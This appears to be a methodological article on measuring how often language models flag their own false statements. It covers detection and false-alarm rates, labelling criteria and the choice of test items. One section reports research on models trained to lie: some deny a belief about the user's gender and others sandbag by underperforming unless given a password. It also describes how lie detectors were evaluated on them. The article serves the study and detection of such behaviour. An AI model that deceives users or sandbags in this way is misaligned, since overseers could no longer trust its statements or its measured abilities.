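# Measuring how often a language model flags its own false statements: labels, test items, matched conditions and reporting

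## What a detection rate measures

A language model's detection rate is the share of its own false statements that it marks as false, or possibly false, when it has the chance to check them. Researchers often report the rate with and without some change, as evidence that the change helps a model catch its errors. The change may be a new wording of the question, a step of written reasoning before the verdict, or additional training.

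The model answers factual questions or writes sentences, and a labeller, either a person or a program, gives each resulting statement a ground-truth label of true or false. The experimenter then shows the model the statements again and asks whether each one is correct. The model flags a statement by marking it as false or possibly false. One run leaves out the change under study (the baseline condition), and another includes it (the treatment condition). Both should use the same set of questions or statements, called the item pool.

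Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model paraphrased each of 26,803 sentences stating known facts to produce a true sentence, then rewrote one key phrase to make it false, so that a musician from Scotland became a musician from Ireland. The false sentences were therefore written for the test and were not errors the model had made unprompted. The model then answered yes or no to whether each true or false sentence contained misinformation. It flagged 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered at once and 58.2% when it first wrote out its reasoning step by step.

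Training can take the place of the reasoning step. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a set of 385 school-level questions, each appearing twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a wrong one. A user then asks whether the previous response was true, and the model learns from examples in which the reply is always honest. The comparison here is between the model before and after this training.

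False statements by language models are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". They do harm because they are plausible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite the lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after submitting research containing invented legal cases that they had believed to be real. Researchers do not agree on what the word means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for that narrow sense because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. The narrow sense suits the study of self-flagging because a flag provides that cue after the model has made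 the statement.

Flags are also easy to obtain, because asking the model a second question requires neither access to its internal states nor a separate database of facts. People who use a model through a company's interface don't have that access, and such a database takes money and work to build, as Kadotani and colleagues point out.

A detection rate is also useful because accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors will pass without warning. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of them. Declining to answer is different from flagging an answer already given, but accuracy can be a poor guide to flagging too. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026),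 in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times by the same procedure on an arithmetic puzzle. The resulting models all solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of their failures that they flagged ranged from 26% to 90%.

### The four counts

Each statement in a test is labeled true or false, and the model either flags it or does not. That gives four counts, and every rate in this field is a fraction calculated from them. Suppose a model has made 1,000 statements, 200 of them false, and checks the same 1,000 under both conditions.

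| Invented example | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| False and flagged | 6 | 24 |
| False and unflagged | 194 | 176 |
| True and flagged | 8 | 64 |
| True and unflagged | 792 | 736 |
| All statements | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The four rates below differ mainly in their denominators, and most misreadings of published results come from assuming the wrong denominator.

| Rate | Fraction | Baseline | Treatment |
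|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | false and flagged ÷ all false | 6/200 = 3% | 24/200 = 12% |
| False-alarm rate | true and flagged ÷ all true | 8/800 = 1% | 64/800 = 8% |
| Precision | false and flagged ÷ all flagged | 6/14 = 43% | 24/88 = 27% |
| Prevalence | all false ÷ all statements | 200/1,000 = 20% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

Detection quadrupled in this invented experiment, but the detection rate leaves out most of the results in the table. The treatment flagged 18 more false statements than the baseline and 56 more true ones, or about three new false alarms for each new catch. Flagged statements were actually false 43% of the time in the baseline and 27% of the time with the treatment. Unflagged statements were barely more reliable with the treatment, since 19.3% of them were false (176 of 912), compared with 19.7% in the baseline (194 of 986).

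The detection rate reflects none of this because it is calculated only from false statements. A model that flagged every statement would have a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%, and its precision would equal the prevalence (20% here), the same as flagging by coin toss. A detection rate should therefore be interpreted only alongside the false-alarm rate from the same run. We need a calculation using both pairs of rates to tell whether the change from 3% detection and 1% false alarms to 12% and 8% reflects better discrimination between false and true statements or only a greater tendency to flag.

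Overall accuracy, the share of statements on which flag and label agree, does not fix the omission, because a model that never flags anything scores well when most statements are true. In the invented example, accuracy falls from 79.8% to 76.0%, and a model that never flagged anything would score 80%, higher than in either condition.

### Reading the counts out of a published study

Few papers report all four counts, but a reader can often calculate them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it its own unaltered answers and had it reply Y or N to whether each was correct. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so the prevalence of false answers was 24.5%. It replied Y to 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones, which gives a detection rate of 32% and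 a false-alarm rate of 2%. Calculated from these rounded percentages, every 1,000 answers would include roughly 78 false and flagged, 167 false and unflagged, 15 true and flagged, and 740 true and unflagged, for a precision of about 84%.

Kumaran and colleagues count endorsements rather than flags, so a reader could easily copy the wrong number from that paper. Their "hit" is a right answer that the model endorses, and their "false alarm" is a wrong answer that it endorses. Their false-alarm rate of 68% is therefore the share of errors the model failed to catch. Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate recall. Medical papers call it sensitivity, give the false-alarm rate as one minus specificity, and use "positive predictive value" for what computer scientists call precision. Because the names vary, it is safer to identify a rate by which statements are in its denominator.

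Kadotani and colleagues report recall and precision but no false-alarm rate, which can be calculated because their test had equal numbers of true and false sentences. For every 100 false sentences, the baseline correctly flagged 21.9. These made up 85.1% of its flags, so it made 25.7 flags in total, 3.8 of them on the matching 100 true sentences. The same calculation for the treatment, with 58.2% recall and 83.8% precision, gives 11.3 false alarms per 100 true sentences. The reasoning step thus raised detection from 22% to 58% and false alarms from about 4% to about 11% (arithmetic on the published figures). Kadotani and colleagues accurately note that precision slipped slightly, but few readers would guess from a 1.3-point drop that the false-alarm rate had nearly tripled. Precision changed little because correct flags increased by almost the same factor.

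That precision also depends on the half-and-half mix of the test. Write *p* for prevalence, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Out of all statements, a share *pD* is false and flagged and a share (1 − *p*)*F* is true and flagged, so that

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *D* and *F* fixed, precision falls as false statements become rarer. The standard example comes from medical testing. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose positive predictive value is 82% when half the population has the condition and 19% when 5% has it.

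Language models in use do not produce equal numbers of true and false statements. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) labelled 800 responses from real conversations held in 2023 and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%). At that prevalence, the reasoning condition of Kadotani and colleagues would have a calculated precision of about 70%, down from 84%, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. That assumption is generous. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but allows that the population under test can shift them indirectly, and planted one-word falsehoods are a very different population from the statements in a user's chat history.

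### Decisions that move the rate

The 3% and 12% in the invented example depend on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. Each of these choices can change one or both figures even when the model's ability stays the same.

The definition of a false statement comes first because it sets the denominator. Suppose that 80 of the 200 false statements were true when the developer collected the training data but have since gone out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that separates hallucination from factual error, would not count these as hallucinations. If the model flagged none of the 80 in either condition, removing them raises the detection rates from 3% to 5% and from 12% to 20%.

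A detection rate also depends on which items are in the pool. In the test by Kadotani and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo with its reasoning step caught more than 80% of the planted falsehoods about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about persons and entertainment, so a pool heavy in geography will produce a higher rate. The source of the errors matters too. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma distinguished wrong answers from right ones much more reliably when another model had produced the wrong answers than when Gemma had produced them itself.

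Someone also has to decide which statements are false, and labellers disagree. When three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations for Ren and colleagues, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.591, where 1 is perfect. Medicine has the same problem. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, doubts about the validity of so-called gold standards have led researchers to use the more modest term "reference standard".

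It is harder to decide what counts as a flag when the model replies in sentences than when it replies with a single letter. In an experiment with a larger model, Feng and colleagues measured how often the model admitted failure in eight training runs, using two methods. The admission rate ranged from 5.6% to 62.8% across the runs when measured with a conservative automatic detector, and from 17.3% to 100% when estimated with a calibration against blind readings of the outputs.

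The two conditions may differ in more than the treatment. For example, an instruction that invites the model to admit ignorance changes which errors it makes. Kim and colleagues took questions that two models had answered wrongly and sorted them by how the models responded to rewordings. The models answered 36% of these questions wrongly every time, without expressing doubt, when the rewordings included no such instruction, and 4% when they included one. If only the treatment prompt contains such an instruction, and the model writes new answers in each condition, the two detection rates are measured on different sets of false statements.

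A prompt can make the model flag more statements of every kind, including true ones, so that the detection rate rises along with the false alarms. The way a result is expressed also matters. A move from 3% to 12% can be reported as a gain of nine percentage points or as a fourfold increase, and if the 3% came from only 6 flagged falsehoods, two more in the baseline would have made the increase threefold.

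## Deciding what counts as a false statement

A study that reports "the share of false statements the model flagged" could be using any of three criteria for falsehood, so a reader has to find out which one produced the labels. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, the model replies "Paris, on the Seine", and the benchmark's reference answer is just "Paris". Under a support criterion, a statement is false if the reference answer does not back it, so this reply is false because the reference does not mention the Seine. Under a factual criterion, a statement is false if it is wrong about the world, so the reply is true. Under a belief criterion, a statement counts only if it is false and the model believed the opposite, and nobody can tell what the model believed from the text of the reply.

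### Unsupported by the reference, or wrong

Benchmarks often supply a reference answer of a few words, while models tend to reply in whole sentences that contain other details as well. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the support and factual criteria formally for this situation, under the names "reference faithfulness" and "factual correctness". Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the reference answers to the question, and *c* a single claim made in *a*. Write *R* ⊨ *c* if the reference answers give enough evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* if they contradict it. Then:

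- under the support criterion, *a* is false if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold;
- under the factual criterion, *a* is false if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c* holds, or which is specific enough to check (a name, date, number or place, for example) and is untrue.

A reference answer can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. If a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference omits, a criterion that counts unsupported claims as false will label the detail false, but a criterion that counts only contradicted claims as false will not. The two criteria give the same labels for most other kinds of answer.

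| Answer, where the reference is "Paris" | Support criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | true | true |
| "Lyon" | false | false |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | false | false |
| "Paris, on the Seine" | false | true |

The support criterion makes sense when a model summarises a document the user supplied, because adding outside information is then a fault even if the information is true. A study of whether models flag their own factual errors needs the factual criterion, because a model that leaves a true remark about the Seine unflagged has not missed an error.

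The factual criterion still depends on the reference answer, because it counts any answer that contradicts the reference as false. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer is labelled false, and the model's correct decision not to flag it counts as a miss. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a language model to check the answer key of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The checking model marked 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer in the key, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. It makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate. *HalluLens* found a much lower rate in its own benchmark, where 2.8% of a checked subset of automatically generated reference answers were incorrect.

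Vague answers also need a rule. Valjakka and colleagues' annotation protocol sorts answers into false and not false, so "I am not sure" gets the same label as a correct answer because it makes no false claim. If a model flags such an answer as possibly wrong, the test records a false alarm, even though the answer contained no true statement to doubt. Experimenters can avoid this by putting refusals and non-answers in a separate category and reporting how many there were.

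A narrower definition, used in *HalluLens*, counts only errors that conflict with the model's training data. Under it, a model that repeats a popular misconception it absorbed in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *HalluLens* therefore classes TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite such misconceptions, as a test of factuality. The distinction helps a developer decide how to fix an error, but it is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. *HalluLens* draws its questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The distinction matters less for self-flagging, because a user who relies on a misconception needs a warning whether or not the model learned it in training.

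### How far the labels moved in 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the criterion. They sampled 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, for a total of 900 answers. A human annotator labelled all the answers under the factual criterion, first comparing each with the reference, then checking Wikipedia or searching the web if the reference did not settle a claim. The annotator labelled 401 answers false and 499 not false.

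A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicted or did not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt counted only contradictions and false specific details as hallucinations, and stated that a claim's absence from the reference is not a contradiction. The table sums the published counts across the three answering models for the two most capable judges.

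| Judge | Criterion in the prompt | True answers labelled false (of 499) | False answers labelled true (of 401) | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Support | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) | 0.71 to 0.76 |

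GPT-5.4 labelled three quarters of the true answers false under the support prompt and 15% under the factual prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less because they were already close to the human labels under the support prompt. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differ. GPT-5.4 arguably followed the support prompt more literally, since a true detail that is missing from the reference is unsupported. Its 381 labels are errors only if the goal is to find factually wrong answers. An experimenter can't assume that a strong judge will apply the intended criterion when the prompt is loosely worded.

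The human labels have weaknesses because they come from a single annotator and nobody recorded how often that annotator had to look beyond the reference answer. But the two annotators disagreed on only about 10% of the answers they both labeled, far too few to account for GPT-5.4's 381.

The factual prompt was also longer than the support prompt and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come from its layout. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual prompt and a support prompt with a decision tree, then ran all four combinations of criterion and layout on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Under the support criterion, kappa was 0.409 with the short prompt and 0.305 with the decision tree. Under the factual criterion, it was 0.714 with the short prompt and 0.739 with the tree. Changing the criterion altered 30% of the labels with the short layout and 34%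 with the tree, while changing the layout altered 4% to 10%. Most of the gain therefore came from the criterion, at least for this judge.

A further experiment tested whether added detail caused the support prompt's wrong labels. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as not false and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, delete everything except the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers. The other 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48. With the support prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 52.9% of the original answers false but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from false to true, and four changed the other way. Added detail caused more than half of the wrong labels in this sample, but it was not the only cause, since 28 answers were still labelled false after shortening.

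Labelling programs that compare an answer only with the reference apply a form of the support criterion, even if their users don't intend it. Valjakka and colleagues tried a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. At its standard setting, it labelled 468 of the 499 true answers false. They also tried ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. Earlier studies of hallucination detectors had used it for labelling, counting an answer as false if it scored below 0.3 or 0.5. The cut-offs that best matched the human labels here were between 0.03 and 0.07, because a long correct answer shares little of its wording with a short reference. Shorter answers would probably need higher cut-offs, so the earlier labels are not necessarily wrong, but they are hard to trust without a check against human labels.

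### What this does to a detection rate

The effect is largest for the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. The human annotator found 153 of them false. Under the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled all 153 false along with 144 of the 147 true ones, for a total of 297. A model that flagged exactly the 153 would have a detection rate of 100% against the human labels and 52% (153/297) against GPT-5.4's.

The same calculation with GPT-5.4's factual labels gives 77%, because the judge still labels some true answers false and some false answers true. With Claude Opus 4.7's labels, the perfect model would score 83% under the support prompt and 85% under the factual prompt. Choosing the right criterion removes much of the distortion, and a statistical correction for judge error can remove part of the rest.

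In a study that compares two conditions, a criterion that understates the detection rate can also show an improvement that never happened. For example, suppose we add invented flags to the same 300 answers. In the baseline, the model flags 30 of the 153 false answers and no true ones. In the treatment, it flags the same 30 and also 60 of the 144 true answers that GPT-5.4 had labelled false.

| Invented flags on the 300 Mistral answers | Baseline | Treatment |
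|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate, human labels | 30/153 = 20% | 30/153 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate, human labels | 0/147 = 0% | 60/147 = 41% |
| Detection rate, GPT-5.4 support labels | 30/297 = 10% | 90/297 = 30% |
| False-alarm rate, GPT-5.4 support labels | 0/3 = 0% | 0/3 = 0% |

This treatment made the model worse, because it flagged 60 correct answers and caught no additional errors. Researchers using the support labels would report that detection had tripled with no increase in false alarms. The false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem because only three answers are labeled "true". In a real experiment, a treatment that makes the model more likely to flag long or detailed answers could produce this pattern.

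A reader can check for the problem in the labelling prompt and in the share of answers labelled false. The prompt should say how to label true details that the reference lacks. GPT-5.4, the judge here, labelled 99% of a model's answers to ordinary trivia and general-knowledge questions false. A rate that high is more likely to come from the criterion than from the model's ignorance.

### When the model's belief matters

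Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They leave out the intention to deceive that everyday usage usually includes. In their example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the claim is false. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no internal sense that they are false.

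A study needs evidence of what a model believed to conclude that it lied, hid something or confessed, but not to conclude that it failed to catch an error. The trivia answers that Gemma failed to flag in the test by Kumaran and colleagues were wrong whatever Gemma believed, so the detection rate of 32% is valid. But that rate cannot show that Gemma knowingly left errors unflagged. The wording of the question also matters, because a model that believed its wrong answer can truthfully say no when asked "Did you lie?", and a study using the factual criterion would count that reply as a missed error.

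It is difficult to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, partly because the task is circular. To label a statement as a lie, the experimenter must already have some way of finding out that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets will therefore tend to contain lies that some method can already expose.

To study lies produced by prompting, Cooney and colleagues paired trivia questions with instructions that pushed the model to lie or to be honest, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A correct answer under the neutral prompt is evidence that the model knows the truth. It doesn't prove that the model still believed it while lying, since an instruction to play a role may lead the model to adopt the false belief temporarily. This filter also depends on the model having a reason to lie. In an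 ordinary trivia test, a model that answers a question wrongly once and correctly another time may just be inconsistent.

A filter like this can greatly change the detection rate. Suppose the statements in the invented example came from prompts that pushed the model to lie, and the model gave the right answer under a neutral prompt for only 50 of the 200 false ones. If these 50 plausible lies include 5 of the 6 false statements flagged in the baseline and 20 of the 24 flagged in the treatment, the detection rates become 10% and 40%, compared with 3% and 12% for all false statements. Both pairs are correct, but the higher pair covers only false statements for which the model could give the right answer.

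Lies produced by training are harder to verify. Researchers train models to hide a behaviour and deny it so that they can test detection methods. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models with publicly available weights and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. In one of these families, the models had learned to underperform on tests unless given a password, and their developers acknowledged that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). A lie detector may fail on such a model because the detector is poor or because the model isn't lying.

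Cooney and colleagues responded by training 13 models, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind acted on the belief that the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers discarded any response from these models if the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the intended belief. Since a model can learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, they also set tasks unlike those used in training, in which the belief would affect the answer without anyone asking about it. For instance, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

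Models trained to believe the user was a particular gender showed that belief in 60% of such cases when based on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6 27B. An earlier model, trained by other researchers to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Even a model that fully held the belief might not reach 100%, because many of the tasks can be answered acceptably without it. These results make it less likely that the models were acting on mere reflex, but a rate of 60% leaves considerable doubt about any single denial.

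The verification also affected which detector looked best. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest statements classified correctly, where 0.5 is chance). The median scores of the three other detectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute the judge's lead partly to their own selection, because they had looked for signs of belief in the same text the judge read. A study of self-flagging would face the same bias if it verified beliefs by asking the model one question and then measured flags with a very similar one.

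A statement must be false to count as a lie, so errors in the reference answers can lead to wrong labels. An earlier dataset treated a model as lying if it answered WMDP questions correctly under harmless wordings but incorrectly under a wording that suggested a harmful purpose. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the samples from one of the tested systems, it disputed the reference answer in 34% of those marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Some of the statements marked as lies may therefore have been true.

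### Answers, sentences and single claims

A labeller can give one verdict to a whole answer, one to each sentence or one to each claim. Valjakka and colleagues label whole answers, and they count an answer as false if any detail is false, even if the main point is right. Long answers are therefore more likely to be false than short ones from an equally reliable model. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims is false with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 5%, an answer with one claim has a 5% chance of being false, and an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance.

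The detection rate also depends on whether the unit is a claim, a sentence or an answer. A sentence or an answer counts as flagged if any claim in it is flagged. Suppose the 1,000 statements in the invented example are single claims from 250 answers, each with two sentences and two claims per sentence. The 200 false claims fill one sentence in each of 100 answers, and the other 150 answers are entirely true. The model flags the same claims as before, never more than one in an answer. A quarter of the true claims it flags are in answers that also contain false claims, as expected by chance.

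| Unit (invented example) | False units | Detection rate, baseline | Detection rate, treatment | False-alarm rate, baseline | False-alarm rate, treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claim | 200 of 1,000 | 3% | 12% | 1% | 8% |
| Sentence | 100 of 500 | 6% | 24% | 2% | 16% |
| Answer | 100 of 250 | 8% | 40% | 4% | 32% |

The model's flags are identical in every row, yet the treatment raises detection by 9 percentage points when the unit is the claim and by 32 when it is the answer. Part of the difference arises because scoring by answer counts a flag on a true claim as a detection if the answer also contains a false one. In the treatment, the model flags 40 of the 100 false answers, but in 16 of them it flagged a true claim and neither of the two false ones. A user who checked the flagged claim in one of those 16 answers would find it correct and might then trust the rest.

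The label should apply to the same unit as the flag. If the model gives one verdict on a whole answer, the study can label whole answers and should report how long they were. If the model marks individual claims, each claim needs its own label, which takes more work because the text has to be divided first. Valjakka and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-4 split generated biographies into single claims and the researchers labelled each claim by hand.

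Splitting an answer into claims does not settle which criterion to use. "Paris, on the Seine" becomes two claims, and the one about the Seine is still true but unsupported by the reference. Smaller units may make the labels more reliable, though. Even under the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the human annotator in the Valjakka study disagreed with the human label on 4% to 5% of answers up to 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Nobody in that study labelled the long answers claim by claim, so we don't know how much a smaller unit would reduce the disagreement. The scores in *HalluLens* don't show this either, because it grades short answers whole and long answers by their claims, on different sets of questions.

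## Choosing the test items

Once a study has defined what counts as false, it needs a supply of false statements. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for hallucination detection, groups the benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural benchmarks consist of a model's ordinary outputs, which researchers then check for errors. In synthetic benchmarks, researchers create the errors on purpose, for instance by altering a correct text. Semi-natural benchmarks use errors that the model made itself, but under conditions that make errors likely, such as when researchers withhold a document it needs.

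Researchers plant falsehoods mainly because natural ones are scarce. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) justifies its synthetic benchmark on the grounds that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate. Two experts who read 1,161 real conference reviews for *HalluPeer* (2026) found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. At that rate, collecting 200 would take about 11,600 reviews. Planted errors are also already labelled, because the experimenter knows which phrase changed. However, they may be easier to detect than a model's own errors, in which case the detection rate would describe errors users seldom meet.

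### What a planted test measures

The test by Kadotani and colleagues is entirely synthetic and has 26,803 pairs of true and falsified sentences. The facts came from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that each link a subject to an object through a relation, such as a musician to a place of birth. The researchers always falsified the object, prompting a language model to replace it with one that still seemed true. When they checked samples by hand, 99% had the intended label.

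Detection varied widely by topic, and so did the apparent benefit of the reasoning step.

| Planted falsehoods, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct answer | With reasoning | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All topics | 21.9% | 58.2% | 36.3 | 2.7 |
| Geography and companies | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| Persons and entertainment | 9.0% | 32.0% | 23.0 | 3.6 |

Reasoning raised detection by more percentage points on geography and companies, but by a larger factor on persons and entertainment. The overall improvement would therefore have been different with another mix of topics, even with the same model and prompts.

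Topic is partly a proxy for how well the model knows the facts. Kadotani and colleagues measured the popularity of a fact by the Wikipedia page views of its subject and object, and sorted the sentences into 20 groups by popularity. The rank correlation between popularity and detection was 0.574 (p = 0.008). With reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B caught 68.5% of its own falsehoods and GPT-4 Turbo caught 58.4% of its own. These rates are harder to interpret because one model may have written subtler falsehoods than the other.

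Kadotani and colleagues acknowledge that falsehoods written on request may differ from real errors. To check, they blanked out the object in each sentence, had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill the gap ten times, and compared its wrong guesses with the planted phrase. In one match, the model said a martial artist came from Brooklyn, the planted phrase, when the correct answer was Manhattan. The median match rate across relations was 3.17%. The median relation had 129 different objects, so the researchers put the chance rate at 1/129, or 0.775%, and concluded that their false sentences "reproduce actual hallucinations".

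The check supports a much weaker conclusion, because about 97% of the wrong guesses differed from the planted phrase. The chance rate also assumes that a random guesser would choose all 129 objects equally often, but some places and professions come up far more often than others. If one popular answer made up 15% of the planted phrases and 15% of the wrong guesses, that answer alone would produce a match rate of 2.25% even if the guesses were independent of the planted phrases.

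The check also doesn't account for which facts are in the pool. A planted test includes many facts that the model recalls reliably, while its own errors cluster among facts it doesn't. In the same experiment, the more often the model filled the blank correctly, the better it caught the planted falsehood. The 58.2% is therefore probably higher than the share of its own errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo would have caught.

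### Easy falsehoods and spectrum bias

Kumaran and colleagues compared planted and unprompted errors on the same 1,929 trivia questions. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each question, and Gemma 3 27B judged these as well as its own answer. In the table, the figure for Gemma's own errors is calculated from the published signal detection statistics, and the other figures come from Gemma's reported acceptance rates.

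| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share flagged |
|---|---:|
| Gemma's own error | about 40% |
| Planted, plausible | 69% |
| Planted, on topic but clearly wrong | 89% |
| Planted, from an unrelated subject | 98% |

Gemma accepted at least 97% of the correct answers in every condition, so a greater readiness to flag everything does not explain the differences. The gap between 40% and 69% has more than one possible cause. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, which helped it reject GPT-4o's wrong answers, whereas its own errors, by definition, came from questions it had got wrong. The three planted rows are better controlled because they used the same questions and prompt, and detection still rose by 29 points as the answers became less plausible.

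In medicine this problem is called spectrum bias, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. If researchers try a diagnostic test on patients with advanced disease, they will measure a higher sensitivity than the test has for early disease, where doctors most need it. Healthy volunteers also set off fewer false alarms than patients whose other illnesses resemble the disease. Similarly, in a test of self-flagging, obviously false statements will raise the detection rate and obviously true ones will keep the false-alarm rate low.

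Newer models show a similar gap. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false citations that researchers had made by altering entries and 66% of those that language models had generated, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap in the same direction. This result concerns how hard the items were, since GPT-5.1 was checking citations in general rather than its own earlier statements. *HALLMARK* also compared its synthetic false citations with real-world ones on title length, number of authors and year, and found no difference large enough to tell the two groups apart. It warns that this does not show the groups are equivalent, partly because each category had only about 5 to 20 real-world examples.

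Researchers in machine translation have had the same dispute. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the hallucinations translation systems produce.

Detection of unprompted errors isn't always low, however. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 school mathematics problems to three older models and asked each whether its own wrong solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 137 of its 168 errors (82%), DeepSeek-Chat 17 of 30 (57%) and Claude 3 Haiku 15 of 148 (10%). Each model judged a different set of errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 62% of its own errors as slips in calculation, while DeepSeek-Chat classified 22% of its own that way. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, detection could fall from one model generation to the next because the easily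 detected errors have disappeared, even if the newer model is no worse at checking.

Planted errors remain useful when a study needs to hold the error constant. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. To calculate the "blind spot", Tsui divides the success rate for errors in the model's reply by the rate for errors in the user's message, then subtracts the result from one. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, so the models recovered roughly a third as often when the error appeared to be theirs. A lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message. With unprompted errors, a model might fail to correct itself just because it doesn't know the answer.

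### Keeping only the statements the baseline missed

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Success in the "own reply" condition was 0% by construction, because an error entered the pool only if the model had failed to correct it. When the models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui acknowledges the selection problem and doesn't calculate a blind spot for these items. Without that caveat, a reader could mistake the figures for an improvement from zero.

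A hypothetical example shows how large such an improvement can be without any treatment. In a set of 200 false statements, the model never flags 100 and flags each of the other 100 with a probability of 0.2, so a baseline run catches about 20, or 10%. An experimenter interested in missed errors drops those 20 and keeps the other 180, which include the 100 that the model never flags and 80 that it sometimes flags. When the experimenter runs the same prompt again, the model flags about 16 of the 80, so detection on the 180 statements appears to have risen from 0% to 8.9%.

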